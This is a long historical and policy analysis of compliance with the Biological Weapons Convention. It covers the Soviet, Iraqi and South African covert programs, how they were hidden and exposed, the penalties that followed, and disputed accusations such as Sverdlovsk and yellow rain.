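Cross and Carus argue that even four programs would be a historically low number. They count seven between the two world wars, when there were far fewer states. But the official list and Poor Toulabi's data, which both contain four countries for recent years, have only Russia and North Korea in common. His other two are Egypt and Israel. Cross and Carus say that reports about those two are old, and that no reliable evidence shows either program continuing into this century. (Israel would not belong on an American compliance list anyway, because it never joined the treaty.)

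The length of the official list also depends on the State Department's criteria for inclusion. In 2005 the department described Iran as having a maturing offensive program. By 2010 it said the available information did not conclusively show that Iran was doing anything prohibited. The 2016 and 2017 editions discussed only Russia, because the department had too little information to include other countries. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019), Russia was again the only country covered in 2018, and the next edition added others. A count based on these reports would fall sharply and then rise, even if the programs themselves had not changed.

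Russia makes accusations too. In June 2026 its defence ministry said that newly declassified American documents supported its claim that laboratories in Ukraine had done military biological work with American funding (Xinhua, *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs*, 2026). The ministry cited a map of Ukrainian laboratories that had studied dangerous pathogens. Such research is dual use, so the map alone can't establish a violation. Russia is also an interested party, since it is at war with Ukraine and is itself accused of having an offensive program.

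### Hidden programs and the problem of size

Intelligence agencies have greatly overestimated some biological weapons programs and greatly underestimated others. Cross and Carus note that the Allies overestimated German biological weapons in the Second World War, while Western governments seem to have had no idea of the extent of Japan's program. Near the end of the Cold War, American intelligence grossly underestimated the Soviet program, which a former head of the US National Intelligence Council called the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War.

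The treaty gave governments a new reason to hide weapons programs, so historians may have found a smaller share of those that started after 1972, which would bias the comparison. As an invented example, if they had found 80 per cent of the programs that started before the treaty but only 50 per cent of those that started after it, the four known starts in each period would imply five real starts before and eight after. The apparent decline would then become a slight increase, from 0.19 to 0.21 starts a year. The opposite bias is also possible, because the treaty gave foreign intelligence agencies and journalists more reason to look for programs.

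Counting programs, even from a complete list, gives equal weight to programs of very different sizes. In a count, the start of Rhodesia's tiny program offsets the end of the American one. Poor Toulabi cites estimates of about 3,400 staff for the American program during the Cold War and 65,000 for the Soviet program at its peak. If these figures are roughly right, the Soviet program later employed about 19 times as many people as the American program that Nixon closed. More people would then have been working on biological weapons after the ban than before it, most of them for the Soviet Union, which had helped write the treaty.

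## How far the ban limited the states that broke it

The Soviet Union helped write the BWC and was one of the three governments that keep the treaty's official documents. It also ran the largest biological weapons program in history. The ban didn't stop that program, but it may have made it slower or less useful, and the histories of covert programs give some evidence on whether it did.

### The Soviet program before the treaty

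*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the Soviet program to a secret decree of 1928, more than forty years before the treaty opened for signature. The country had just been through wars in which disease caused more casualties than weapons did. The standard history is Leitenberg and Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), based on interviews with about a dozen former scientists from the program and dozens of other people.

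In 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov, who headed the armed forces, announced that the Soviet Union was "fully prepared" to use gas and germs against an enemy that used them first. Zilinskas writes that other leaders considered this a gross indiscretion because they wanted the world to think that only capitalist states had such weapons. The Geneva Protocol allowed the Soviet Union to own them, so its leaders were hiding a lawful program, and the BWC can't be the only reason the later, unlawful program was secret.

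By the late 1960s the Soviet program was stagnating. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who worked in its later phase, claimed it was so unproductive that the military command considered closing it. Zilinskas offers two explanations. Most senior officers had come to think that nuclear weapons made biological weapons unnecessary, much as American officials told Nixon in 1969. Soviet biology was also still recovering from Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whose false theories of heredity had been official doctrine until 1964. But some people in Moscow evidently wanted to continue. A secret decree of August 1967 reportedly called for preparations to match the American program, although the former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff could find only a reference to it in an archive index.

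### The decision to expand

Zilinskas gives two men most of the credit for reviving the program. One was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who had access to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and knew how far Soviet biology had fallen behind the West. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly sent the Communist Party's Central Committee a memorandum arguing that the country needed modern biotechnology to develop biological weapons. This account comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, a laboratory director who defected in 1989. He had heard about the memorandum from friends but never read it.

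The other man was General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the military's biological work since the 1950s. He needed an answer to colleagues who thought the work was useless, and Ovchinnikov's new science gave him one.

Leitenberg's testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), says that the Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the program at the end of 1971. Zilinskas puts the decision between 1969 and 1971. Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025) dates the founding decree to 1971. On any of these dates, the Soviet government had decided to expand the program before it signed the BWC in April 1972, so it did not sign in good faith.

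The Soviet program grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, which belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and to a new organisation called Biopreparat. Leitenberg writes that at least seven or eight were standby plants, which were to begin mass production if a major war with the United States seemed likely.

### How the Soviet Union hid the work

Biopreparat looked like a civilian enterprise but answered to the 15th Directorate, the defence ministry's department for biological weapons. Amy Smithson, who has visited 16 former Soviet weapons facilities, writes that many Biopreparat sites also made medicines and veterinary products, some for export. The cover was believable because the Soviet Union already had a large civilian industry making such products.

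According to Zilinskas, the Soviet government classified its biological weapons program even more highly than its nuclear one because biological weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, were about to become illegal. The extra secrecy is the treaty's most direct known effect on the program, and it made the program harder to find.

Managers also deceived their own scientists. Smithson describes four levels of access. Most recruits thought they had taken jobs studying disease. Those who reached the second level heard that their work would defend the country against an aggressive American program. Only those who reached the third level learned that the work was offensive. One scientist threw up within minutes of learning the secret. Many objected to the work but believed they could not safely leave.

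These precautions look like the N in the condition for compliance, which is the burden of running a program that nobody has exposed. The state had to build a false civilian organisation and lie to the people it depended on. But it could bear this burden because its scientists had no free press, independent court or opposition party to turn to.

Its size did not expose it either. The earlier arithmetic on whistleblowing assumed that each person had a one-in-ten-thousand chance each year of telling the outside world. The program had about 65,000 staff at its peak. Suppose it averaged half that number over the 17 years from 1972 to 1989, when Pasechnik became the first senior scientist to defect. That is

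32,500 × 17 = about 550,000 person-years

for one informed defector, a rate more than fifty times lower than the assumed one. (Most of the staff knew too little to expose the program, and other Soviet sources did tell Western intelligence about the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk.) A norm that relies on insiders to report violations is evidently much weaker in a police state.

### Whether Soviet leaders thought the United States was cheating

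The United States helped create this suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive program. Leitenberg writes that the National Security Council and the CIA discovered the deception only in early 1971, and that it had stopped by mid-year.

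Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the deception "a horrendous mistake" in their 2012 history (Federation of American Scientists, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*). They suggested that it may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax (Bangor Daily News, *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, 2012). Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that, judging by his interviews with Soviet officials and scientists, the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He also noted that it does not appear in the available Central Committee papers. But those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about a decision made around 1971.

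Soviet leaders may have believed the United States was cheating even without the deception. Former scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they all had to attend KGB briefings on the supposed American program. Some saw the briefings as a crude appeal to patriotism. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officers must have known that the Americans had ended their program, but did not necessarily tell the generals and politicians. Military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities, which helped the armed forces get money.

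In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a delegation through former American weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories. He complained about the "superficiality" of the visit. The Soviets came to claim that the Americans had moved the work to universities and private companies, which a tour of empty army buildings could not disprove. The visit took place after the decision to expand, so it can't have influenced that decision. But it illustrates how hard it is for an innocent state to prove its innocence under an unverified treaty.

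### The appeal of a secret lead

Zilinskas concludes that the military justification for the program was to give the Soviet Union powerful weapons that its rivals did not know about and could not defend against. If so, the ban made violating it more attractive, because B, the gain from a secret program, rose when other states disarmed.

This motive is hard to reconcile with a sincere belief that the Americans were cheating. Leaders who thought the United States had a large secret program would have expected a race rather than an easy lead. Officials may have held different beliefs, or the program's supporters may have used whichever argument suited the listener. Nobody has found documents that would show which explanation is right.

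It is also unclear how the Soviet Union meant to use the weapons. Some of the scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed thought they were for attacking the survivors of a nuclear war, and many named China as the target, but none had the clearance to see war plans. Leitenberg points out that the only part of the United States within reach of the delivery systems he could confirm was Alaska, which leaves Europe and China as the likely targets.

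### Pressure from scientists and the military

The best-supported motive was to get money and influence for Soviet biology, and it had little to do with foreign threats. Several interviewees said that Ovchinnikov was not personally interested in biological weapons but saw them as a way to get both. According to a quotation that may be apocryphal, he said that the Central Committee would never fund medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Still, Zilinskas reports that the former weapons scientists nearly all agreed that Ovchinnikov was the most influential person in winning political support.

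If this is right, arguments about poor military utility could not have stopped the program, because its supporters also wanted laboratories, equipment and promotion. Legal arguments would have had little effect unless someone powerful made them, and there is no sign that anyone did. Brezhnev left military decisions to the defence ministry, and a former Soviet analyst recalled that the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, never seriously challenged those decisions. Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that communists had to "string along with the capitalists for a while" to get their credits and technology, and would continue massive military programs meanwhile. That suggests he saw no conflict between signing agreements and arming, though he was talking about relations with the West in general.

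The evidence for all of these explanations is thin, and much weaker than the evidence that the Soviet Union decided to violate the treaty. The Soviet documents from the time of the decision remain secret, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas write that Russia has made it a crime to disclose information about the program. Most of the people who have talked were civilian scientists who took no part in top-level decisions. Zilinskas's reconstruction relies heavily on what officials "probably" read, heard or thought. In a study of some 900 pages, he and Leitenberg acknowledged that they could not say definitively why the Soviet Union had wanted the weapons or whom it meant to attack.

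### Iraq and South Africa

Iraq had signed the BWC but not yet ratified it, so it had only the weaker duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Smithson traces the revival of Iraq's program in the 1980s to Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, the war with Iran, and Iraq's success with chemical weapons. The treaty is not among the considerations she describes. Iraq was already openly violating the Geneva Protocol by using gas against Iranian troops, so it had little reason to worry about a treaty it had not ratified.

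Iraq hid its biological weapons work. It presented the research as agricultural, bought supplies in the name of the health ministry and converted a vaccine plant. Only a handful of people made the main decisions. Secrecy kept Iraq from openly threatening anyone with the weapons, although Saddam Hussein told his officers in 1984 that threatening an enemy with a weapon could achieve more than using it. He also had a reason for secrecy besides the ban, because Israel had bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981 and might attack other weapons sites it found.

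South Africa was a full party to the treaty, so it was as clearly bound as the Soviet Union, but historians have little evidence that anyone considered the treaty before approving the work. The government would have kept its covert operations secret under any law. It hid the program behind front companies that looked like private laboratories, which also helped it evade the UN arms embargo of 1977. In both countries, then, the ban at most added to existing reasons for secrecy.

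### Whether hiding made the programs less productive

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that secrecy slows learning, which leads to the middle position that covert programs can go ahead but work badly. Her evidence in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) comes partly from interviews that she and a colleague held with former weapons scientists, technicians and managers from the United States and the Soviet Union.

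The Arms Control Association's *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons* (2015), a review of the book by the biologist Kavita Berger, summarises the contrast she draws between the American and Soviet programs. American scientists could discuss problems with colleagues in universities, industry and allied countries. She attributes this openness to the fact that the BWC had not yet banned the weapons. Soviet institutes kept their scientists apart to protect the secret, and the KGB placed agents among them. Some scientists invented results to escape punishment for slow progress, and others followed orders they knew were technically impossible. Conditions varied between institutes, and one director protected his staff from political interference and let them work together openly.

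Secrecy also affects staffing. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains that a covert program needs people who won't defect, so it tends to choose loyalty over competence. Iraq replaced capable scientists with politically reliable ones. In South Africa, a dentist loyal to the program's head ran one of the facilities. Managers who lack the skills for their jobs may then add more secrecy to hide their failures.

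Cover duties presumably limited weapons work, because a plant that has to make real medicines to look innocent can't work on weapons full time. But nobody has measured this effect, and running a real factory may also have taught the staff useful skills.

Some of the Soviet results fit her argument. The Soviet program was expanded to use genetic engineering, yet Leitenberg says that the weapons in the 1990 stockpile still contained traditional strains. Smithson, however, writes that some engineered strains did become weapons before the money ran out in 1991, though even in her account the most novel work never reached production.

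Secrecy may also explain why there is almost no known doctrine for using the weapons, since an army can't train with a weapon its planners don't know about. Zilinskas examined two volumes of interviews, recorded between 1990 and 1993, in which former senior Soviet planners and analysts discussed strategy at length. The words "biology" and "biological" never appear in them. He thinks this is mainly because very few people, even on the General Staff, knew that the program existed.

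Smithson disagrees, and describes a detailed doctrine that assigned different agents to different kinds of target, including American cities to be attacked with intercontinental missiles. Much of her account comes from Kenneth Alibek, the senior defector whom Koblentz also relied on. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that the missile system was never finished or tested. Alibek may have seen real plans for weapons that did not yet exist, which would reconcile some of the evidence. The planners may also have had reasons to avoid the subject, because Russia admitted to the program only in 1992.

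### How much of this the ban caused

Showing that the ban made these programs less productive requires separating its effects from the programs' other problems. Soviet factories that made legal goods also falsified their records, as Smithson notes, because central planners set targets that nobody could meet. The Soviet Union compartmentalized all its secret military work, including the nuclear program, which was legal and succeeded. Secrecy was also normal for biological weapons with or without a treaty. Cross and Carus add that only two countries, the United States and Egypt, ever publicly disclosed a biological weapons capability while they had one.

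The American program was lawful, but it also had serious problems. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that it was poorly coordinated, repeatedly reorganised and given low priority, according to a roundtable of reviews from ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security. Berger notes that American facilities, unlike Soviet ones, often lacked people who could turn basic research into a weapon.

The Soviet program's history does not support a simple version of the argument that the ban limited states that broke it. The program was stagnant in the late 1960s, when it was still lawful, and became much more ambitious in the 1970s, when it was unlawful. More money and the end of Lysenko's influence probably explain the improvement. The program might have done even better without the treaty, but its improvement shows that other causes mattered more.

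Sheer size could also make up for inefficiency. For secrecy to cancel out the Soviet program's nineteenfold advantage in staff over the American one, it would have had to cut each person's output by about 95 per cent, and nobody suggests a loss that large. The ISSF reviewers report that the Soviet Union produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria after signing the BWC, despite the inefficiencies. (American agencies thought that Alibek had exaggerated the quantities, but Smithson writes that visits to the plants revealed astonishing capacity.)

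The argument is more convincing for small programs, which can't replace lost knowledge by hiring thousands of people. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts only the United States and the Soviet Union as having succeeded in developing biological weapons, and considers even their success limited. She may underrate Iraq, which produced and stockpiled large quantities of agents and delivery systems between 1988 and 1991, according to the foreword to Leitenberg's *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005). Iraq's scientists also started with little relevant experience, so they would have had considerable difficulty even if they hadn't needed to hide their work.

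### What secrecy protected

Secrecy protected the Soviet program from people who might have closed it. Doubts about the weapons' usefulness had helped to end the American program and had threatened the Soviet one. After the Soviet program expanded, few of the people in Moscow who might have raised those doubts again knew enough to do so. Zilinskas writes that the decision to expand bypassed many of the organisations that normally took part in weapons planning, partly because they knew nothing about the new biology.

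Secrecy could have made the Soviet program last longer than an open one. The publisher's summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history describes hugely expensive research that "added nothing to the country's security". An open review might have reached that conclusion much earlier. The ban may therefore have made the program both less useful to the army and harder to cancel.

Secrecy protected the Soviet program even from the country's leaders. Leitenberg says that military officials habitually lied about it to Mikhail Gorbachev and the Politburo, although Gorbachev certainly knew the program existed. In November 1986 officials began to discuss destroying the stockpiles while keeping the rest of the program, but destruction apparently did not start until late 1989. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin promised to abolish the program and dismiss the officers who had run it. The officers kept their posts,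 and outsiders still do not know whether all the work stopped.

These delays suggest that a violator's next government cannot easily return to compliance. A new leader may decide to end a secret program because of a norm, but he then depends on the people who hid it to tell him what it includes.

### Whether the lack of inspections invited the violation

Zilinskas lists six factors behind the Soviet decision, including the high probability of keeping the program secret. Secrecy preserved surprise and let Moscow appear to comply with the treaty. The chance of exposure, p in the condition, was so low that even a severe penalty would have done little to deter cheating. On this view, the drafters made cheating attractive by leaving out inspections.

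The argument is plausible, but no known document shows Soviet officials weighing the risk of detection before they decided. Zilinskas inferred that they did from how the program later worked. At most, the lack of inspections removed a reason for leaders to refuse Ovchinnikov money for biology. It can't explain why he wanted the money, or why the Soviet Union had a program in 1928.

The other negotiators probably could not have obtained inspections. If they had insisted on them, the Soviet Union might well have refused to sign the BWC of 1972. That refusal would not have made the Soviet program any smaller, and the Soviet Union could then have expanded it legally and perhaps used it openly as a threat.

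Later events show how much inspections depend on a state's consent. In September 1992 Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit its military biological sites. Leitenberg writes that Russian negotiators then dragged out talks on the details until the talks collapsed in 1996, and that the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014. Iraq could not refuse inspections after its defeat in 1991. UN inspectors forced the government to admit that it had made biological weapons, which Smithson takes as proof that inspections can work even though much of the equipment has civilian uses. But the Security Council had imposed those inspectors' powers on Iraq, and no government has accepted anything comparable under the BWC.

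## What violators paid when they were exposed

Three states' secret programs have been exposed in enough detail to show the consequences of exposure for each state, which are C in the condition for compliance. The Soviet Union appears twice in the table because an accident raised suspicions about it ten years before defectors described its program.

| Case | Who revealed it, and when | Delay | What followed |
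|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk outbreak | The US government raised it publicly in 1980 | 5 years after the treaty took effect | Private protests and Soviet denials |
| Soviet program | Vladimir Pasechnik told Britain in 1989; President Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 | 14 and 17 years after the treaty took effect | More private protests, a few visits, Western aid |
| Iraq | Iraq admitted it to UN inspectors in 1995 | 21 years after its first program began, 4 years after it ratified | Inspectors destroyed its main plant; an embargo dating from its invasion of Kuwait continued |
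| South Africa | Witnesses described it at public hearings in 1998 | 17 years after the program began | No known foreign sanctions; a criminal trial that ended in acquittal |

The long delays protected the people who had made the decisions. By the time Boris Yeltsin admitted the Soviet program, Brezhnev, Ovchinnikov and Smirnov were all dead.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, killed 68 people, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials believed that spores had escaped from a military laboratory, which suggested that it held more anthrax than peaceful work could justify.

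The United States raised the outbreak at the treaty's first review conference, in March 1980, but only after the parties had agreed their final declaration. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London describes the episode in *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), a paper for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. She notes that nobody took the case to the Security Council, probably because the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation. The two governments discussed it between themselves and resolved very little. Leitenberg, in slides for CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, counts six or seven American protests under Presidents Carter and Reagan. He summarises the Soviet replies as "You are harming the BWC" and "You are destroying détente". Soviet diplomats used appeals to protect the treaty to discourage questions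 about whether their country had broken it.

In 1980 the United States imposed a grain embargo on the Soviet Union and boycotted the Moscow Olympics over the invasion of Afghanistan. It took no comparable measures over the anthrax outbreak, though it was clearly willing to punish Moscow.

Proving where the Sverdlovsk anthrax came from took fifteen years. In *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979*, Meselson and colleagues (1994) worked out where the victims had been. Most lived or worked in a narrow zone that ran from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Livestock died farther south along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. Bad meat would not have produced this pattern, so the researchers concluded that the anthrax came from the laboratory.

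In the 1980s, when Soviet health officials presented abroad their explanation that tainted meat caused the outbreak, Meselson found it plausible. He changed his mind because of interviews, medical records and a map, without needing to see inside the laboratory. So even a modest right to investigate unusual outbreaks might have exposed the violation in 1979, if the Soviet authorities had let the victims' families talk.

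### Quiet protests after the first defection

Pasechnik, the laboratory director who defected in October 1989, gave Western governments their first detailed account from inside the Soviet programme. Soviet officials knew what he could reveal and started arguing about how much to admit. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) contains translations of some of their papers. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information with the Americans. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected that an exchange would contradict every Soviet claim never to have had biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry backed down the next day.

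The American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990. Leitenberg told Congress that over the next fourteen months, senior American and British figures pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, as many as fifteen times. They did so privately, an approach Leitenberg's slides sum up as "Let's settle quietly." Gorbachev was dealing with German reunification, food shortages and hardliners in his own government, and neither the Americans nor the British wanted to weaken him further.

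Private pressure achieved little. In August 1990 Shevardnadze went to meet James Baker, the US secretary of state, with talking points that included "We have no biological weapons." (In his memoirs he called lying "always unproductive", although it had delayed an admission by about eighteen months.)

Norm theory relies heavily on public disapproval to punish violators. The two governments with the best evidence kept it from the public, and from most other parties to the treaty, for about two years. Their choice may have been sensible, since they had a great deal to gain from Gorbachev's survival. But they ranked the ban on biological weapons well below Germany and nuclear arms control, and a future violator with something to offer could expect similar treatment.

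### Yeltsin's admission, the visits and the aid

American pressure contributed a lot to Yeltsin's admission in early 1992, and new defectors kept the pressure on him. In September the US, UK and Russian governments issued a joint statement in which Russia said it had ended offensive research and dissolved the department responsible for it. Russia also said it had halved the staff of its military biological programs and cut their research funding by 30 per cent. Some of the remaining money presumably paid for legitimate defence, but outsiders could not tell from the statement how much.

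The best account of the visits is by David Kelly, a British biologist who took part in all of them. The first American and British team went to four institutes in January 1991, before the joint statement. Kelly (2002) writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* that the long negotiations beforehand gave the Soviet side time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At one institute, officials cited quarantine rules to close off rooms. At another, technical staff admitted to smallpox research, but senior officials then contradicted them.

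Visitors returned to Russia in October 1993 and January 1994 (dates a British minister later gave in Hansard, the record of Parliament) and saw four sites. At three of them, Kelly's team found signs of forbidden work since 1975, including space for machinery to fill weapons, but no "smoking gun". The visits confirmed what Pasechnik had told the West about the places he knew, but the visitors never reached the military laboratories.

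The public learned almost nothing from this. In Hansard (1994), a defence minister said that the agreement allowed the three governments to exchange information only in confidence, so he could not reveal what they had found. A government that wanted to condemn Russia had to rely on what the American and British governments said.

The investigation also burdened the accusers, because the Soviet Union, and later Russia, insisted on visits in return. In December 1991 a Soviet team toured old American weapons sites, saw derelict equipment from before 1969, and claimed that the United States was keeping a capability in reserve. In 1994 Russian visitors asked to see two sites belonging to Pfizer, the American drug company, which let them in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thinks the drug industry's hostile reaction contributed to the American rejection in 2001 of the verification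 protocol, which would have allowed inspections in all member countries.

The process ended with a letter from the Russian foreign minister to the American secretary of state in April 1996, which the Americans never answered. It failed mainly because of Russian obstruction, but by then the Americans had apparently lost interest too.

Meanwhile, the West was paying some of the institutes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons*, thousands of scientists from the program lost work when the money ran out. American and European aid helped convert many institutes to civilian research, which gave foreigners regular access to them. This was probably a much better way to keep expertise from spreading than punishment, but it did little to deter violations. Kelly complained in 2002 that many senior directors from the weapons program were still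 in their jobs.

In April 2002 the US government declined to certify that Russia was complying with its obligations. Rissanen (2002), in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*, notes that this hampered the American program for reducing the danger from Russia's old weapons complex. The attempt to penalize Russia was, in effect, delaying work that protected Americans.

### Iraq and South Africa

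Iraq faced far harsher penalties than the Soviet Union, mainly because it had invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. The Security Council imposed a trade embargo in August 1990, within days of the invasion. In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat, the Council passed Resolution 687, which required Iraq to give up its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons programs and its long-range missiles under international supervision. The Council would lift the embargo on Iraqi exports only once Iraq had complied.

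For four years, Iraq denied having made biological weapons. In July 1995 it admitted to producing biological agents. In August Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run the weapons programs, fled to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted that it had also filled weapons with the agents. UN inspectors destroyed the main production plant in 1996. The embargo on Iraq lasted until after the American-led invasion of 2003.

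The BWC was responsible for little of this penalty. Nobody brought a complaint under the treaty against Iraq, which had ratified it only in 1991. The embargo was already in place when the biological program came to light, and it covered every kind of weapon that Resolution 687 prohibited. If Iraq had stayed out of Kuwait, the program would probably have remained secret for longer and might have gone unpunished.

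Iraq's incentives to comply were also muddled. In Paxton's collection, Amanda Moodie Muldowney, who had recently worked at the US National Defense University, reviews what other governments can do to a violator. She cites research finding that sanctions work better when the target knows exactly what it must do to have them lifted. Iraq had such conditions in writing, but American officials said repeatedly in the 1990s that the embargo should stay while Saddam Hussein ruled, which gave him less reason to tell the truth.

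A change of government exposed South Africa's program. The United States and Britain had already protested privately to President F. W. de Klerk. The public learned the details in 1998 from the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which was investigating apartheid-era crimes. Wouter Basson, who had led the program, stood trial on charges including murder and fraud, and a judge acquitted him in 2002.

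No foreign government is known to have imposed sanctions on South Africa over the program. By 1998, sanctions would have punished Nelson Mandela's government, whose supporters had been among the program's targets. Punishing Russia in 1992 posed a similar difficulty, since Yeltsin could blame its program on the Soviet Union, which he had helped to dissolve. Secret programs often become known because a regime has fallen, and other governments have little desire to punish its successor.

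### Accusations that nobody could settle

In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal toxins as weapons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Refugees from Laos had described a "yellow rain" that fell from aircraft and made people ill. If the charge was true, the Soviet Union had broken the BWC and helped poison civilians.

A group of UN experts investigated the charge in 1981 and 1982. They could not enter the three countries, so they interviewed refugees across the border and reached no firm conclusion. Meselson and other scientists then found that the yellow spots consisted largely of pollen, and argued that they were the droppings of wild honeybees. British and American government laboratories did not find the toxins in further samples. Leitenberg also notes, in slides for CISSM, that the Soviet program never produced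 such toxins. The charge now looks mistaken, but the United States has not withdrawn it. Some of the refugees may have been attacked with something else, but investigators could have checked this only by going there at the time.

Cuba made the next formal accusation, claiming that an American aircraft had released a crop pest over the island in 1996. The parties held a consultative meeting on the charge in 1997. UNIDIR's paper records that both governments were satisfied with how the meeting went, even though it left the question open. The parties also disagreed on whether the treaty applied. *The INTENT Framework*, by Bijl, Cürük and Ding, notes that Denmark and the Netherlands thought it did not cover insects.

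Russia took the procedure further in 2022, some months after it invaded Ukraine. It accused Ukraine and the United States of running illegal biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. A consultative meeting that September was inconclusive because the parties disagreed on whether the claims had merit, according to Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022). In October Russia filed a complaint with the Security Council under Article VI, the first in the treaty's history, and proposed a commission to investigate.

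When the Council voted on 2 November, China and Russia voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes, so this one would have failed even without a veto. Muldowney regards the complaint as an abuse of the procedure for political ends, and most Western governments agreed. The abstentions are harder to interpret. Some governments may have disbelieved Russia but wanted to stay out of the quarrel, and others may have felt unable to judge.

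States made false accusations of germ warfare long before the treaty. The Soviet Union, China and North Korea accused the United States of using germ weapons in the Korean War, and Leitenberg writes that Soviet Central Committee papers from 1953 explicitly describe the charges as fraudulent. Researchers did not see those papers for decades.

An innocent state can voluntarily invite visitors. Georgia did this in 2018 after Russia made allegations about laboratories there, and the foreign experts who toured its main public health laboratory saw nothing inconsistent with peaceful work. Their report may have reassured governments that were willing to believe it. Russia continued to make accusations about the laboratory, and it could argue that Georgia had decided what the visitors saw.

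Some invented numbers show what an inspectorate would add. Suppose a neutral government thinks an accusation is as likely to be true as false. Guilty and innocent states both deny such charges, so a denial leaves the chance of guilt at 50 per cent. Now suppose that inspectors would find evidence in 60 per cent of guilty states, and would wrongly think they had found it in 5 per cent of innocent ones. If they report evidence, the chance of guilt becomes

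(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 92 per cent.

If inspectors find nothing, the probability that the state is violating the ban falls to about 30 per cent. So even inspectors who miss two violators in five would make it easier to punish the guilty and clear the innocent. They would do worse if the host could restrict them as Russia did in the 1990s.

Without inspections, governments mostly believe their allies. Accusations can stay unresolved for years whether they are true, like the one about Sverdlovsk, or false, and a violator can answer a true accusation with a false one. Muldowney draws on a 1961 article by Fred Iklé, later head of the US arms control agency, who predicted that violators would obstruct inspectors, blame the other side first and accuse it of fabricating evidence. She thinks Russia has done all of this. In October 2026, Euronews' *Death in Russian lab raises questions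 over bioweapon research* (2026) reported on a new case. Forty-seven years after Sverdlovsk, the treaty still gives other governments no right to investigate on site.

### Sanctions since 2020

The United States has recently begun to penalise Russian biological weapons work more directly. In August 2020 the Commerce Department restricted exports to the Russian defence ministry's 48th Central Scientific Research Institute and its branches. NE Global's *New wave of U.S. sanctions target Russia’s foreign suppliers and industrial base* describes the institute as responsible for protecting Russian forces against disease and associated with the biological weapons program. One of its branches is the laboratory in Yekaterinburg that leaked anthrax in 1979, 41 years before the restrictions.

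In May 2024 the U.S. Treasury (2024) imposed financial sanctions on three entities and two people for buying supplies for military institutes in Russia's chemical and biological weapons programs. The State Department sanctioned three government bodies and four companies at the same time. In June the Treasury included suppliers of the same programs in a much larger round of sanctions.

These measures probably add little to the penalties Russia already faces for its war in Ukraine. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search*, the Treasury's public database, lists the 48th Institute under a general order on harmful Russian activities. The May 2024 round coincided with separate penalties for using a chemical weapon against Ukrainian troops, so even then biological work was not the only reason to act.

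Chemical weapons have also remained the main concern in Britain, which imposed sanctions in July 2026 on nine Russian people and entities for developing them, according to ABC News' *UK sanctions Russian labs and people over chemical weapons used on Navalny* (2026). Poisonings leave victims whose blood can reveal what was used, but a suspected biological program leaves much less evidence to show the public. Muldowney reports that Germany, France and Sweden have brought court cases against Syrian officials over chemical attacks, and there is no comparable case for biological weapons.

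### Whether the penalties were typical

Iklé doubted that world opinion would hurt a violator much, because he thought people would soon forget the violation. The cases here mostly support him. But they may understate how severely an ordinary government would be punished, because governments that expected severe punishment were the least likely to start a program.

The three violators had unusually little to fear from exposure. The Soviet Union was a superpower with a UN Security Council veto. Iraq was already using poison gas against Iran without serious consequences. South Africa was already under an arms embargo and widely isolated because of apartheid. A country that depends on allies and trade, such as Canada or Japan, would have much more to lose, though nobody knows how much because no such country has been caught.

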